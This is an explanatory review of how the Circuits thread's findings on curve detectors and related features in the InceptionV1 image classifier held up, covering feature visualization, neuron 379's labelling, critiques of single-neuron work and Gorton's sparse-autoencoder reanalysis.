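# Curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and the universality claim: how the Circuits thread's findings about InceptionV1 held up

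## What the Circuits thread claimed about InceptionV1

The Circuits thread is a series of articles about the inner workings of one image classifier, InceptionV1. A group based at OpenAI published it in the online journal *Distill* between 2020 and 2021. The group tried to work out what each neuron detects, and then to explain the detection from the weights, the numbers the network learns in training. The thread's standard examples became curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to curved lines, and high-low frequency detectors, which respond where a fine texture borders a coarse or smooth one. The group also conjectured that other networks form the same detectors and connect them in the same way, an idea it called universality. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes the thread as the original project of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse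 engineer trained networks.

In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the thread, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed treating single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious study, much as biologists began to study cells once they had microscopes. Most interpretability research aimed instead at a simple account of a whole network's behaviour.

### The network

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, won the 2014 ImageNet challenge, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) trained it on about 1.2 million labelled images in *Going deeper with convolutions*. The five best guesses of an ensemble of seven copies missed the correct class on 6.67% of the test images. A single copy, given one view of each image, had an error rate of 10.07% on the validation images by the same measure. The labels name whole objects, many of them dog breeds, and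 none marks a curve or a texture, so any detector for such things is a by-product of learning to sort objects.

A photograph enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional layer then slides a set of small filters across the grid. At every position a filter multiplies its weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero (engineers call this last step a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). Each filter thereby produces a new grid of numbers, called a channel, and the next layer takes the stack of channels as its input. In the Circuits articles a "neuron" usually means one whole channel, that is, one detector that the layer applies at every position. Its activation at position $(x,y)$ is

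$$a_j(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_j+\sum_i\sum_{u,v} w_{ij}(u,v)\,a_i(x+u,\,y+v)\Big)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the layer before, $w_{ij}(u,v)$ is the weight that connects the two neurons at offset $(u,v)$, and $b_j$ is a constant. If the weight at some offset is positive, activity of neuron $i$ there pushes neuron $j$ up, and if it is negative, activity there pushes neuron $j$ down. For a filter five positions wide, the connection between two neurons is therefore a 5×5 picture of pluses and minuses, and most of the thread's claims about mechanism are readings of such pictures.

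The thread concentrated on the first five layers, which hold 1,056 neurons between them.

| Layer | Neurons | Grid of positions | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 112×112 | 7×7 filters on the pixels |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 56×56 | 1×1 filters |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 56×56 | 3×3 filters |
| mixed3a | 256 | 28×28 | Inception module |
| mixed3b | 480 | 28×28 | Inception module |
| mixed4a | 512 | 14×14 | Inception module |

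The grid shrinks because pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, halve its width and height. Seven Inception modules follow mixed3b, starting with mixed4a, and the last feeds the classifier.

An Inception module runs four branches in parallel on the same input and stacks their outputs. In mixed3b, 128 neurons come from 1×1 filters, 192 from 3×3 filters, 96 from 5×5 filters and 64 from a pooling branch. Large filters over hundreds of channels require a lot of computation, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches begin with a bottleneck, a layer of 1×1 filters that compresses the input. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, the bottleneck reduces 256 channels to 32. This makes the weights harder to interpret, because no single weight joins a mixed3a neuron to a mixed3b neuron in that branch. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and treated the product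 as the connection. They acknowledged that this leaves out the ReLU between the two steps, so the pictures in the thread show a close approximation of what the network computes.

### Three claims

"Zoom In" made three claims that later work tested. The first is "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." The essay's glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a number that goes up when some property is present. The essay equated features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in one layer, and often a direction is a single neuron. The second claim is "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them, and those in the thread often have fewer than a dozen features. Olah and colleagues added that both features and circuits "can be rigorously studied and understood",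 which is a much stronger claim than that they exist. The third claim, universality, is "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

"Zoom In" called all three claims "deliberately speculative". It modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern cell theory, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The paper saw value in stating a strong version of an idea that might prove false. It also acknowledged that other researchers had already suggested the claims about features and universality.

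The Circuits thread uses the term "family" throughout for a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The usual example is the curve detectors of mixed3b. Each responds to a curve with a radius of around 60 pixels in its own orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons detect more than one thing, which makes the claim about features harder to work with. Neuron 55 of mixed4e, a layer well past the middle of the network, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections that can't be considered separately.

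Their explanation was superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. The evidence was a circuit in which a mixed4c neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature has no neuron of its own and is spread across a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Suppose, for illustration, that a car activates five neurons, each of which normally responds to a different sort of dog. One active neuron could indicate a car or a dog, but no dog activates all five, so a later neuron can detect the car by adding them up. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Many features can be stored this way because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

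Cammarata, who was listed second on the 2020 essay and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, took back this reading of both examples in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata argues that no later neuron reads out the combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing the car there. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that the group ever showed. Cammarata attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's late layers to architectural problems and weak tools, and reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, make 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. According to a newsroomamerica.com item (2026) that relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, the new account of the cat-and-car neuron is that it responds to a V shape common to both. The 2020 essay had ruled this out because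 feature visualization showed eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, and the same news item reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it little more than a hunch. Work on language models points partly in the same direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. But this measures what neurons contribute to the output, and a neuron could still fire on several unrelated inputs. The result is also weak evidence about a 2014 image classifier. Superposition in InceptionV1 is best treated as an open question, and the dispute over these two examples concerns deeper layers than those containing the curve and high-low frequency detectors.

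### Looking at what a neuron detects

Much of the thread's evidence takes the form of feature visualizations, images that a computer synthesises to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017) sets out the method. It starts from random noise. Because the network is differentiable, one can compute how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, and then nudge every pixel in the direction that raises it:

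$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\,\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial I}$$

Here $I$ is the image, $A_j$ the activation of neuron $j$ over all positions and $\eta$ the step size. Without constraints, repeating this many times gives an image full of high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognisable. So researchers may penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns survive. Some add a learned model of natural images, which produces the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the neuron and what from the added model.

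A dataset example is a natural image, or a crop of one, that activates the neuron strongly and is found by searching through photographs. In a photograph, whatever activates the neuron is mixed with things that merely tend to appear beside it, whereas everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation. However, optimisation usually returns a single extreme case, while a search through photographs can also find weak and middling ones. For example, for neuron 143 of mixed4a, plain optimisation produced eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture was the better description. The dataset examples supported this description, and one showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. Later experiments tested how much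 people learn from such images.

### Seven arguments for a feature

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves, because no single kind of picture is enough to show what a neuron detects. They meant the same kinds of argument to be used on other neurons too.

| Argument | What it involves for a curve detector | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimised to make the neuron fire contain curves | Optimised images |
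| Dataset examples | The photographs that activate it most show curves in the expected orientation | Natural images |
| Synthetic examples | It fires for drawn curves near its orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners | Synthetic stimuli |
| Joint tuning | As a dataset example rotates, one neuron falls silent and the next in the family starts to fire | Natural images, rotated |
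| Feature implementation | The incoming weights amount to a readable algorithm for detecting curves | Weights |
| Feature use | The outgoing weights lead to detectors of circles, spirals and 3D curvature | Weights |
| Handwritten circuit | A copy with every weight set by hand behaves much like the original | Weights |

Dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves are old methods from visual neuroscience. The weights add a complete record of the connections, which neuroscientists can rarely get. But the weights are not fully independent evidence, because reading a curve-detecting algorithm off them requires already knowing that the neurons they come from detect smaller curves and lines. That knowledge comes largely from the same synthetic images and photographs.

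The essay claimed only that the seven arguments together show that curves make these neurons fire, that each neuron prefers its own orientation, and that any other stimulus that makes them fire is either rare or weaker. The arguments cannot exclude a rare second use, and many small weights in the circuit remained unexplained. The group thought that all seven would also work for high-low frequency detectors with some adjustment. For later features, such as a neuron that responds to dog heads at any angle, synthetic stimuli are laborious to make (the essay suggests rendering a 3D model of a dog's head), and the arguments from weights are easier to apply.

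### Evidence for universality

The third claim, universality, had much less support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in AlexNet (an influential classifier from 2012), InceptionV1, its successor InceptionV3 and residual networks. They also found them in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, and in plain convolutional networks that they trained from scratch. All of these networks learned from photographs, so the evidence covers a narrow range of tasks.

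Earlier researchers had found that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated. The essay argued that this was not enough to establish universality, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would correlate strongly on ImageNet and still be different features. Researchers would have to characterise several features properly and show that the same features form in many models. To extend the claim to circuits, they would then have to find matching features across several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model. The essay suggested that predicting a feature from artificial networks and then finding it in a brain would be extremely strong evidence. If universality failed, circuits research could continue, but findings about one network would reveal little about the next.

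The findings about curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors can hold up in three senses. First, the neurons respond as the thread reported, including on images that the original group did not choose. Second, the weights produce that response in the way the thread described, and anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights are edited. Third, researchers find the same thing elsewhere, in networks with other architectures and training data or in an animal's visual system. A neuron could pass the first test and fail the other two, for instance if it detects curves reliably but by a mechanism that differs from the thread's description and that no other network shares.

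## Ten neurons that respond to curves

"Curve Detectors" (2020) studies ten neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer that respond to curves. It concentrates on which images make them fire and leaves most of the weights for a later article. The Circuits group's immediate goal was to convince sceptics that at least this one kind of meaningful neuron exists. The group chose curves because researchers widely accepted that the first layer of an image network often learns edge detectors, and curve detectors are a modest step beyond those. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the neurons are close enough to the input for the group to trace every connection back to the pixels.

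### Four claims

People who disagree about whether a neuron "detects curves" may mean different things by the phrase, so the group split the idea into four claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | Main behavioural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves | Feature visualization, attribution |
| Generality | It fires for curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture | Drawn curves |
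| Purity | It has no meaningful second function | Labelled photographs |
| Family | The ten neurons together cover every orientation | Tuning curves |

A neuron could satisfy some of these claims and fail others. A neuron that responded to clock faces, for example, would fire for many images with curves but fail on causality. Purity is the hardest to establish because it concerns every image the neuron might receive, and the group defended the weaker claim that any second function must be rare. Weak responses to straight edges and angles don't count against purity on this view because they result from how the network builds a curve detector. None of the four claims is about whether the network needs these neurons to classify images, which matters for the critics discussed below.

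Much of the evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire comes from feature visualization. Every optimised image contained a curve, even when the group also optimised for images that differed from one another. If a neuron responded about equally to two unrelated things, the varied images should have shown both. But optimised images would not reveal a weak response to something else, so the group turned to photographs.

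### Neuron 379 on photographs

The photographic experiments took a lot of manual work, and the group did them only for neuron 379 of mixed3b (3b:379 in the thread's notation). It recorded the neuron's value before the ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which also shows how close the neuron came to firing when it was silent. The average was about −200, and the neuron fired in 11% of cases across the dataset. The frequency of firings fell exponentially with their strength.

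The group then sampled images at random from every level of activation, instead of looking only at the top few. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualization. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly misaligned or flawed in some other way. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation, so a curve that far off suppresses the neuron more than an image with no curve.

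Many of the images that most activated neuron 379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To find out what in each image was responsible, the group used a form of attribution, multiplying the activation of each mixed3a neuron by the weight connecting it to neuron 379. The value before the ReLU is a weighted sum, so each product is one input's contribution. The group then synthesised pictures of the contributions, including the inhibiting ones, and these showed curves.

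One member of the group also labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. The sample included a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation, so that rare strong activations were well represented. An image counted as a curve if it had a curve of roughly the right orientation across most of its width, and as an imperfect curve if that curve had at least one significant defect. Images without a curve were labelled "unrelated", and a fourth label covered curves more than 45 degrees off. The labels separated well by activation, but many images that made the neuron fire were labelled "unrelated".

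The group's explanation was that many of these images contain faint curves that the labeller had missed. After hundreds of curves, the labeller began to see afterimages and couldn't tell a subtle curve from an illusion, but the attribution pictures showed curves there. The group even suggested that the neuron is better than a human at this task. That may be right, but the evidence is partly circular. Neuron 379 takes much of its input from mixed3a neurons that detect smaller curves and lines, so a picture assembled from their contributions will tend to contain curved strokes. The labeller also knew the hypothesis, so a second labeller who didn't would have been a better check than the attribution pictures.

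### Which firings should count

The labelled sample over-represents strong firings by design. When the group weighted the labels by how often each level of activation occurs in ImageNet, strong firings almost disappeared from the chart, and the neuron fired weakly or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves. By a simple count of images, neuron 379 therefore looks like a poor curve detector.

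The group argued for a different measure, contribution to expected value, which weights each firing by its strength. The share of the neuron's average activation that comes from images with label $c$ is

$$\text{share}(c)=\frac{\sum_a a\,P(a)\,P(c\mid a)}{\sum_a a\,P(a)}$$

where $a$ is the activation after the ReLU, $P(a)$ is how often that activation occurs, and $P(c\mid a)$ is the fraction of images at that activation with the label. Here is an example with invented numbers, for 1,000 image crops.

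| Response | Crops | Activation of each | Crops labelled as curves | Total activation | Activation from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 890 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 90 | 10 | 9 | 900 | 90 |
| Medium | 15 | 100 | 9 | 1,500 | 900 |
| Strong | 5 | 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | 41 | 4,400 | 2,990 |

The neuron fires for 110 crops, of which 23 (21%) show curves. By contribution to expected value, curves account for 2,990 out of 4,400, or 68%. The difference is largely due to the 90 weak firings, which make up most of the count but only a fifth of the activation. Without them, the two figures would be 70% and 83%.

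Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of the real neuron's expected value. The group attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

Weighting by strength makes sense because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so in the example a strong firing moves the next layer forty times as much as a weak one. The group considered the measure conservative, since a pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood and would often discard weak firings. Still, 55% is less impressive than the strong cases suggest, and it has no baseline. Labelling a neuron outside the family in the same way would have shown what share curves account for by chance. The group also introduced the measure in response to an unflattering count, which makes the result weaker than if they had fixed the measure in advance.

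The choice of measure is still unsettled. Cammarata, who did the labelling in 2020, now estimates how many neurons in language models have a single job, and acknowledges that the answer depends heavily on how far into the weak activations one looks. Cammarata now thinks researchers should trust each neuron's natural range of activation and not impose one standard on all neurons.

The group didn't provide a precision-recall curve, the usual way to grade a detector. Precision is the fraction of firings above some threshold that are correct, and recall is the fraction of all true cases that the neuron catches. The group objected that recall would depend mostly on the huge number of images where the neuron doesn't fire strongly, so a small rate of labelling error there would badly distort it. In the invented example, the neuron catches 23 of 41 curves if every firing counts, a recall of 56%.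 But if the labeller had wrongly marked 2% of the silent crops as curves, that error would account for all 18 missed curves, and the true recall would be 100%. The objection is fair, but the number of real curves neuron 379 misses is still unknown.

### Drawn curves and angles

Clear curves are rare in photographs, and nobody has recorded their radius or orientation, so the group drew its own curves, varied their orientation and curvature, and mapped the neuron's response to each combination. The most effective drawings pushed neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset, so the neurons can respond strongly to a curve that isn't part of an object such as a clock or wheel. These drawings resembled the feature visualizations in both orientation and curvature.

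The responses form a triangle on the resulting maps because the neurons tolerate a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. A circle contains curves of every orientation and a straight line contains none, so a tighter arc can be rotated further and still include the piece of curve a neuron detects. The best evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general is that they also tolerate changes of colour and brightness, and that filling in the shape makes little difference.

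Straight edges partially excite the neurons within a narrow band of angles, as one would expect if an edge is treated as a curve of infinite radius. To test whether the neurons respond to anything with the right orientation, the group used drawn angles, each made of two straight arms that meet at a corner. The map of responses showed two separate lines, one for each arm as it lined up with the preferred curve. The strongest response came where the lines touched, at the angle that most resembled that curve. When the group rounded the corner in steps until it became a smooth arc, the peak response rose at every step. A neuron sensitive only to the orientation of a line would not be expected to respond more as the corner disappears, so the experiment could have contradicted the hypothesis that these neurons detect curves. The group acknowledged that angles are only one of countless alternative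 shapes.

The drawings also exposed a weakness. Thin wisps run through the triangles where a barely perceptible change in orientation or curvature alters the response by several standard deviations. The group called the neurons fragile and expected worse cases in the full space of pixels, where an adversary can vary far more than two properties. It had seen the same fragility in the edge detectors of conv2d1, so the problem isn't specific to curves. The claim of generality therefore holds for the broad pattern of responses, but much less well for any single image.

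The other weakness is combing. Short lines perpendicular to the curve, on either side of it, excite the neurons further, so the ideal stimulus is a curve with bristles. The group offered several explanations and had no favourite:

- Many curves in the modern world have such lines, for instance the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
- The neurons may help to detect fur in some contexts.
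- Perpendicular lines may give the curve more contrast with its surroundings.
- Combing may be a side effect of a shortcut in the wiring that separates one strong line from a repeating texture.

Line detectors show combing too, and so do curve detectors in other networks, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Combing still complicates the purity claim, because if the neurons do help detect fur, they have a second function, however modest. It also mattered in practice. The group built a prototype that used the neurons to trace curves in photographs, and the tracings contained unwanted perpendicular lines.

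### The gaps in the family

The neurons' joint tuning curves on natural images supported the claim that they form a family. As the photographs rotated, each neuron's response peaked around its preferred orientation, and "Curve Detectors" concluded that the neurons together span all orientations.

The results for drawn curves were less tidy. The group plotted the responses as a radial tuning curve, in which orientation runs around a circle and distance from the centre shows the strength of the response, so each neuron appears as a petal. The plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The group explained the gaps partly by "double curve" detectors, neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations, which help to fill them.

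This partly supports the claim, but it relies on neurons outside the ten. Olah and colleagues defined curve detectors narrowly, excluding neurons that use curves as parts of larger shapes such as circles, spirals and S-shapes. Classifying a neuron is sometimes a judgement call. Neuron 406 of mixed4a looks like a detector of upward curves with odd responses at two other angles, but photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant. Curve detectors in the earlier layers conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which the group called echoes, but the ten in mixed3b do not.

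Taken literally, the family claim is the only one of the four that the group's own data contradict. Several experiments that agree with each other support causality and generality, but the evidence for purity comes mainly from one neuron and one labeller.

### What critics of single-neuron work ask for

In the best-known methodological criticism of this kind of research, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relies too much on intuition and pictures, which can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not they are accurate. They counted the Circuits group's work among the approaches that make claims based only on visualization or qualitative properties.

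One of their complaints is that an image optimised to activate a neuron may not represent how the neuron normally behaves. They borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random noise but its "optimal" image may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like noise. The curve experiments hold up well against this criticism, because the Circuits group sampled the whole range of activation and tested the neurons on drawings that were not made by optimisation.

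The curve study only partly meets the demand for numbers. It reports how often neuron 379 fires, what share of its activation comes from curves and how strongly it responds to drawings. It has no precision-recall curve or comparison neuron, though Leavitt and Morcos specifically ask for baselines. They also ask researchers to check that an explanation helps people, which the study did not attempt.

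They mainly ask for hypotheses that an experiment could refute, preferably ones about what a neuron does for the network. They rank example hypotheses from weak to strong, and the strongest is about curves. The claim that neurons selective for some feature exist ranks near the bottom, because finding such neurons rarely tells us whether the network relies on them. The strongest hypothesis predicts that switching off curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a competing hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons. In that case, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

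The behavioural study of the ten neurons did not include this experiment. Its claims are falsifiable, and the angle test is a good example, but they concern what makes the neurons fire. On the ladder, they rank above a claim of mere existence and below a causal claim about classification. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly rates the hypotheses of mechanistic work in general as weakly to moderately falsifiable.

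Leavitt and Morcos also review evidence that single neurons matter less than they seem to. In some experiments, neurons that respond selectively to one class of object were no more important to a network's accuracy than unselective ones, and training a network to avoid such selectivity did little harm. This evidence transfers poorly to curve detectors, which aren't selective for a class because they fire for clocks, wheels and cups alike. Whether a network could do without curve detection is a separate question. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that switching off a neuron in a trained network shows what happens when the network loses a part it learned to rely on, but can't show whether it had to learn that part in the first place.

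Other objections come from researchers who judge interpretability by whether it gives engineers something they can use. They say that authors choose neurons and circuits that make good stories, study tasks that are too simple, and depend on human labour that cannot scale to large models. The Circuits team sampled the images in the curve study at random, which answers the charge of cherry-picking for the images, but it chose the neurons because they were promising. The study doesn't answer the other objections. Analysing ten neurons took months, although the team maintained that the basics of a family are usually clear at a glance. The team's curve tracer was a prototype that it expected conventional algorithms to beat. These critics grant that the analysis of curve detectors is unusually thorough and leaves little room to doubt how the neurons work.

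The concern about scale remains. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* claims more broadly that no interpretability finding has stood the test of time, including feature visualizations of single neurons. That claim is partly fair about practical usefulness, but it is wrong about whether curve detectors behave as reported, because the main measurements have been reproducible.

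### Repeating the measurements

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, by Liv Gorton of Cellware Labs, is the closest thing to an independent replication. Gorton showed the mixed3b neurons synthetic curves over a range of orientations and radii and redrew the radial tuning curves. The neurons again responded to their own orientations, with gaps in the orientations they covered. The paper focuses on what fills these gaps, and reports additional curve features, spread over several neurons, in a number of them.

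Gorton used a version of InceptionV1 that other programmers had converted from the TensorFlow software library to PyTorch, and found that the conversion had introduced small differences in a normalisation layer, which rescales activations. These differences significantly changed the model's behaviour, so Gorton corrected them before running the experiments. Anyone who tests the thread's numbers on an unchecked copy may be measuring a somewhat different network.

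Gorton followed the original group's stimulus design and thanked Olah for feedback, so the replication is more independent in its execution than in its conception. It confirms the responses to drawn curves but does not repeat the hand labelling of neuron 379, on which the 55% figure and much of the purity claim depend.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, redrew the tuning curves and also found that the neurons cover orientation coarsely, with gaps. This is a weaker check because Cammarata co-wrote the paper, but it also offers a new interpretation of the family. Using a method that looks for small groups of directions in a layer's activations, Fel and colleagues found one group that stays active for curves of every orientation and encodes the angle continuously. On this reading, the ten neurons are partial views of a single representation, and the gaps are the parts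 of it where no individual neuron points. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the radial tuning curve to curve features in a newer type of image model.

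## Curve detectors that single neurons missed

The ten curve neurons of mixed3b leave gaps in the orientations they cover. InceptionV1 either barely responds to curves in these gaps or represents them with several neurons together, in a pattern that would go unnoticed if neurons were studied one at a time. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton looked for such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a tool better known from research on language models.

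### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of a larger one. Take one position in an image and list the activations of all the neurons in a layer at that position. This list is a vector $x$ with one entry per neuron, and the autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, a fixed pattern of activity across the layer's neurons. The nonnegative number $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that pattern is present in $x$, and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder computes $f_i(x)$ by applying a ReLU to a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, so a single neuron in the next layer could in principle detect the same feature.

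Training adjusts the weights and directions to make the following loss small, where $\hat x$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with feature activation and so pushes most features to zero on any given input. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ stops the autoencoder from reducing this penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the number of neurons, so a factor of 8 on a group of 96 neurons gives 768 features.

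An invented example shows why this might recover features that no single neuron represents. Suppose a curve bulging to the left activates neurons A and B at 5 each, and a curve bulging to the right activates A and C at 5 each. Neuron A then seems to detect two different things. If the autoencoder described the left curve with one feature for A and another for B, the penalty would be proportional to 5 + 5 = 10. If it used one feature pointing along A and B together, the penalty would be proportional to only about 7.1, the length of the vector (5, 5). The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder to learn patterns that recur in the data, whether or not they line up with a neuron. It would do so even if the larger network made no use of those patterns, which is the method's main weakness as evidence.

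### Gorton's reanalysis

Gorton trained autoencoders on the five layers that the Circuits thread had studied most closely.

| Layer | Part of the layer | Penalty $\lambda$ | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Whole layer | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 2 |
| conv2d1 | Whole layer | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 4 |
| conv2d2 | Whole layer | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 4 |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | $3.5\times10^{-6}$ | 8 |
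| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | $3.5\times10^{-6}$ | 8 |

Gorton sampled activation vectors at ten positions in each ImageNet training image and trained the autoencoder until it had processed 5 billion vectors. The 1.2 million images gave roughly 12 million different vectors, so the autoencoder processed each one several hundred times.

Most positions in a photograph are background and produce small activations, so Gorton saved computation by sampling positions in proportion to the size of their activations. This concentrates the autoencoder's training on places where the layer responds strongly, so the learned features are less informative about weak activations, which were the hard cases when the Circuits group labelled photographs for neuron 379.

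The second shortcut was to train on only one branch of mixed3a and one of mixed3b. Gorton expected the network to keep each feature in the branch with the most suitable filter size, and the Circuits group had already found that curve detectors were concentrated in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. But an appendix in the latest version of the paper reports that when Gorton trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together, many features drew on neurons in several branches. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. The features concentrated there tended to be curve detectors, so the shortcut affected the curve results less than it would have affected results for other features. Autoencoders trained on one branch will still miss features that span several.

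To judge what a feature detects, Gorton used feature visualizations and photographs drawn from ten equal bands of activation, not just the photographs with the strongest response. Gorton also repeated the drawn-curve test from 2020. Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that no neuron responded to, filling several gaps in the radial tuning curve.

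The autoencoder also split neurons that had been hard to interpret into separate features. Neuron 44 of conv2d1, which the Circuits group could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast and complex edge-like patterns. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. It appeared to split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, both in the same orientation.

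The most striking case was neuron 359 of mixed3b, one of the "double curve" neurons. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features. Two each detected curves in a single orientation, but the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher values of the penalty $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

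One would expect this if the double curve were a poor description that a stricter autoencoder abandons. In the invented example above, a feature for neuron A alone is a double-curve feature, and an autoencoder that uses it needs a separate active feature for B or C. But a stricter autoencoder favours the sparser description regardless of what later layers do with neuron 359. Two orientations can also belong to one object, as with the mixed4a neuron whose odd responses turned out to be to the tops of cups and pans. Gorton's experiment shows that the activations can be described well without a double-curve feature, but not that InceptionV1 treats the two curves as separate things.

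The autoencoder had no labels and no instruction to look for curves, yet it found features that closely matched the neurons described in 2020. This makes it less likely that the Circuits researchers saw curve detectors because they wanted to. But those neurons are not the whole family, because the layer also carries information about curves in the gaps between their orientations.

Gorton called the paper a "very early report" and didn't try to show systematically that its examples are typical. The paper covers one network, shows only some of the new curve features and doesn't give the total. It also doesn't estimate what share of all the learned features are interpretable. Gorton didn't switch off any of the new features to see how later layers or the classification changed, so the evidence is only about what the activations contain.

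### The faulty copy of InceptionV1

Gorton had to correct the copy of InceptionV1 from Lucent, a PyTorch library for feature visualization. Gorton compared the copy with the original TensorFlow model and found an error in local response normalisation, which divides each neuron's activation by a quantity that grows with the activity of neighbouring channels at the same position. InceptionV1 applies this step twice before its first Inception module, so an error there changes the input to mixed3a, mixed3b and every later layer. Gorton submitted a correction to the library.

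If a study that used Lucent's uncorrected copy failed to reproduce a number from the thread, someone would need to repeat it on the corrected model before counting the failure against the thread. A study that reproduced a broad pattern, such as a neuron's preferred orientation, is more trustworthy, because the pattern held despite a change that Gorton says significantly altered the model's behaviour. Exact activation values are the least trustworthy. Researchers can quickly check how the two versions differ by running a few images through both and comparing the activations layer by layer.

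### Ten features or one orientation?

The extra features that fill the gaps raise the question of how many curve detectors there are. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, took a step towards an answer by building rotation into the autoencoder. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several sets of activations, for instance from different layers. Gorton used 32 versions of each image, 16 rotations and their mirror images. The crosscoder received mixed3b's activations for the original image and was trained to predict the activations for all 32. Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of weights, which describe how the layer's response changes when the image is rotated or reflected.

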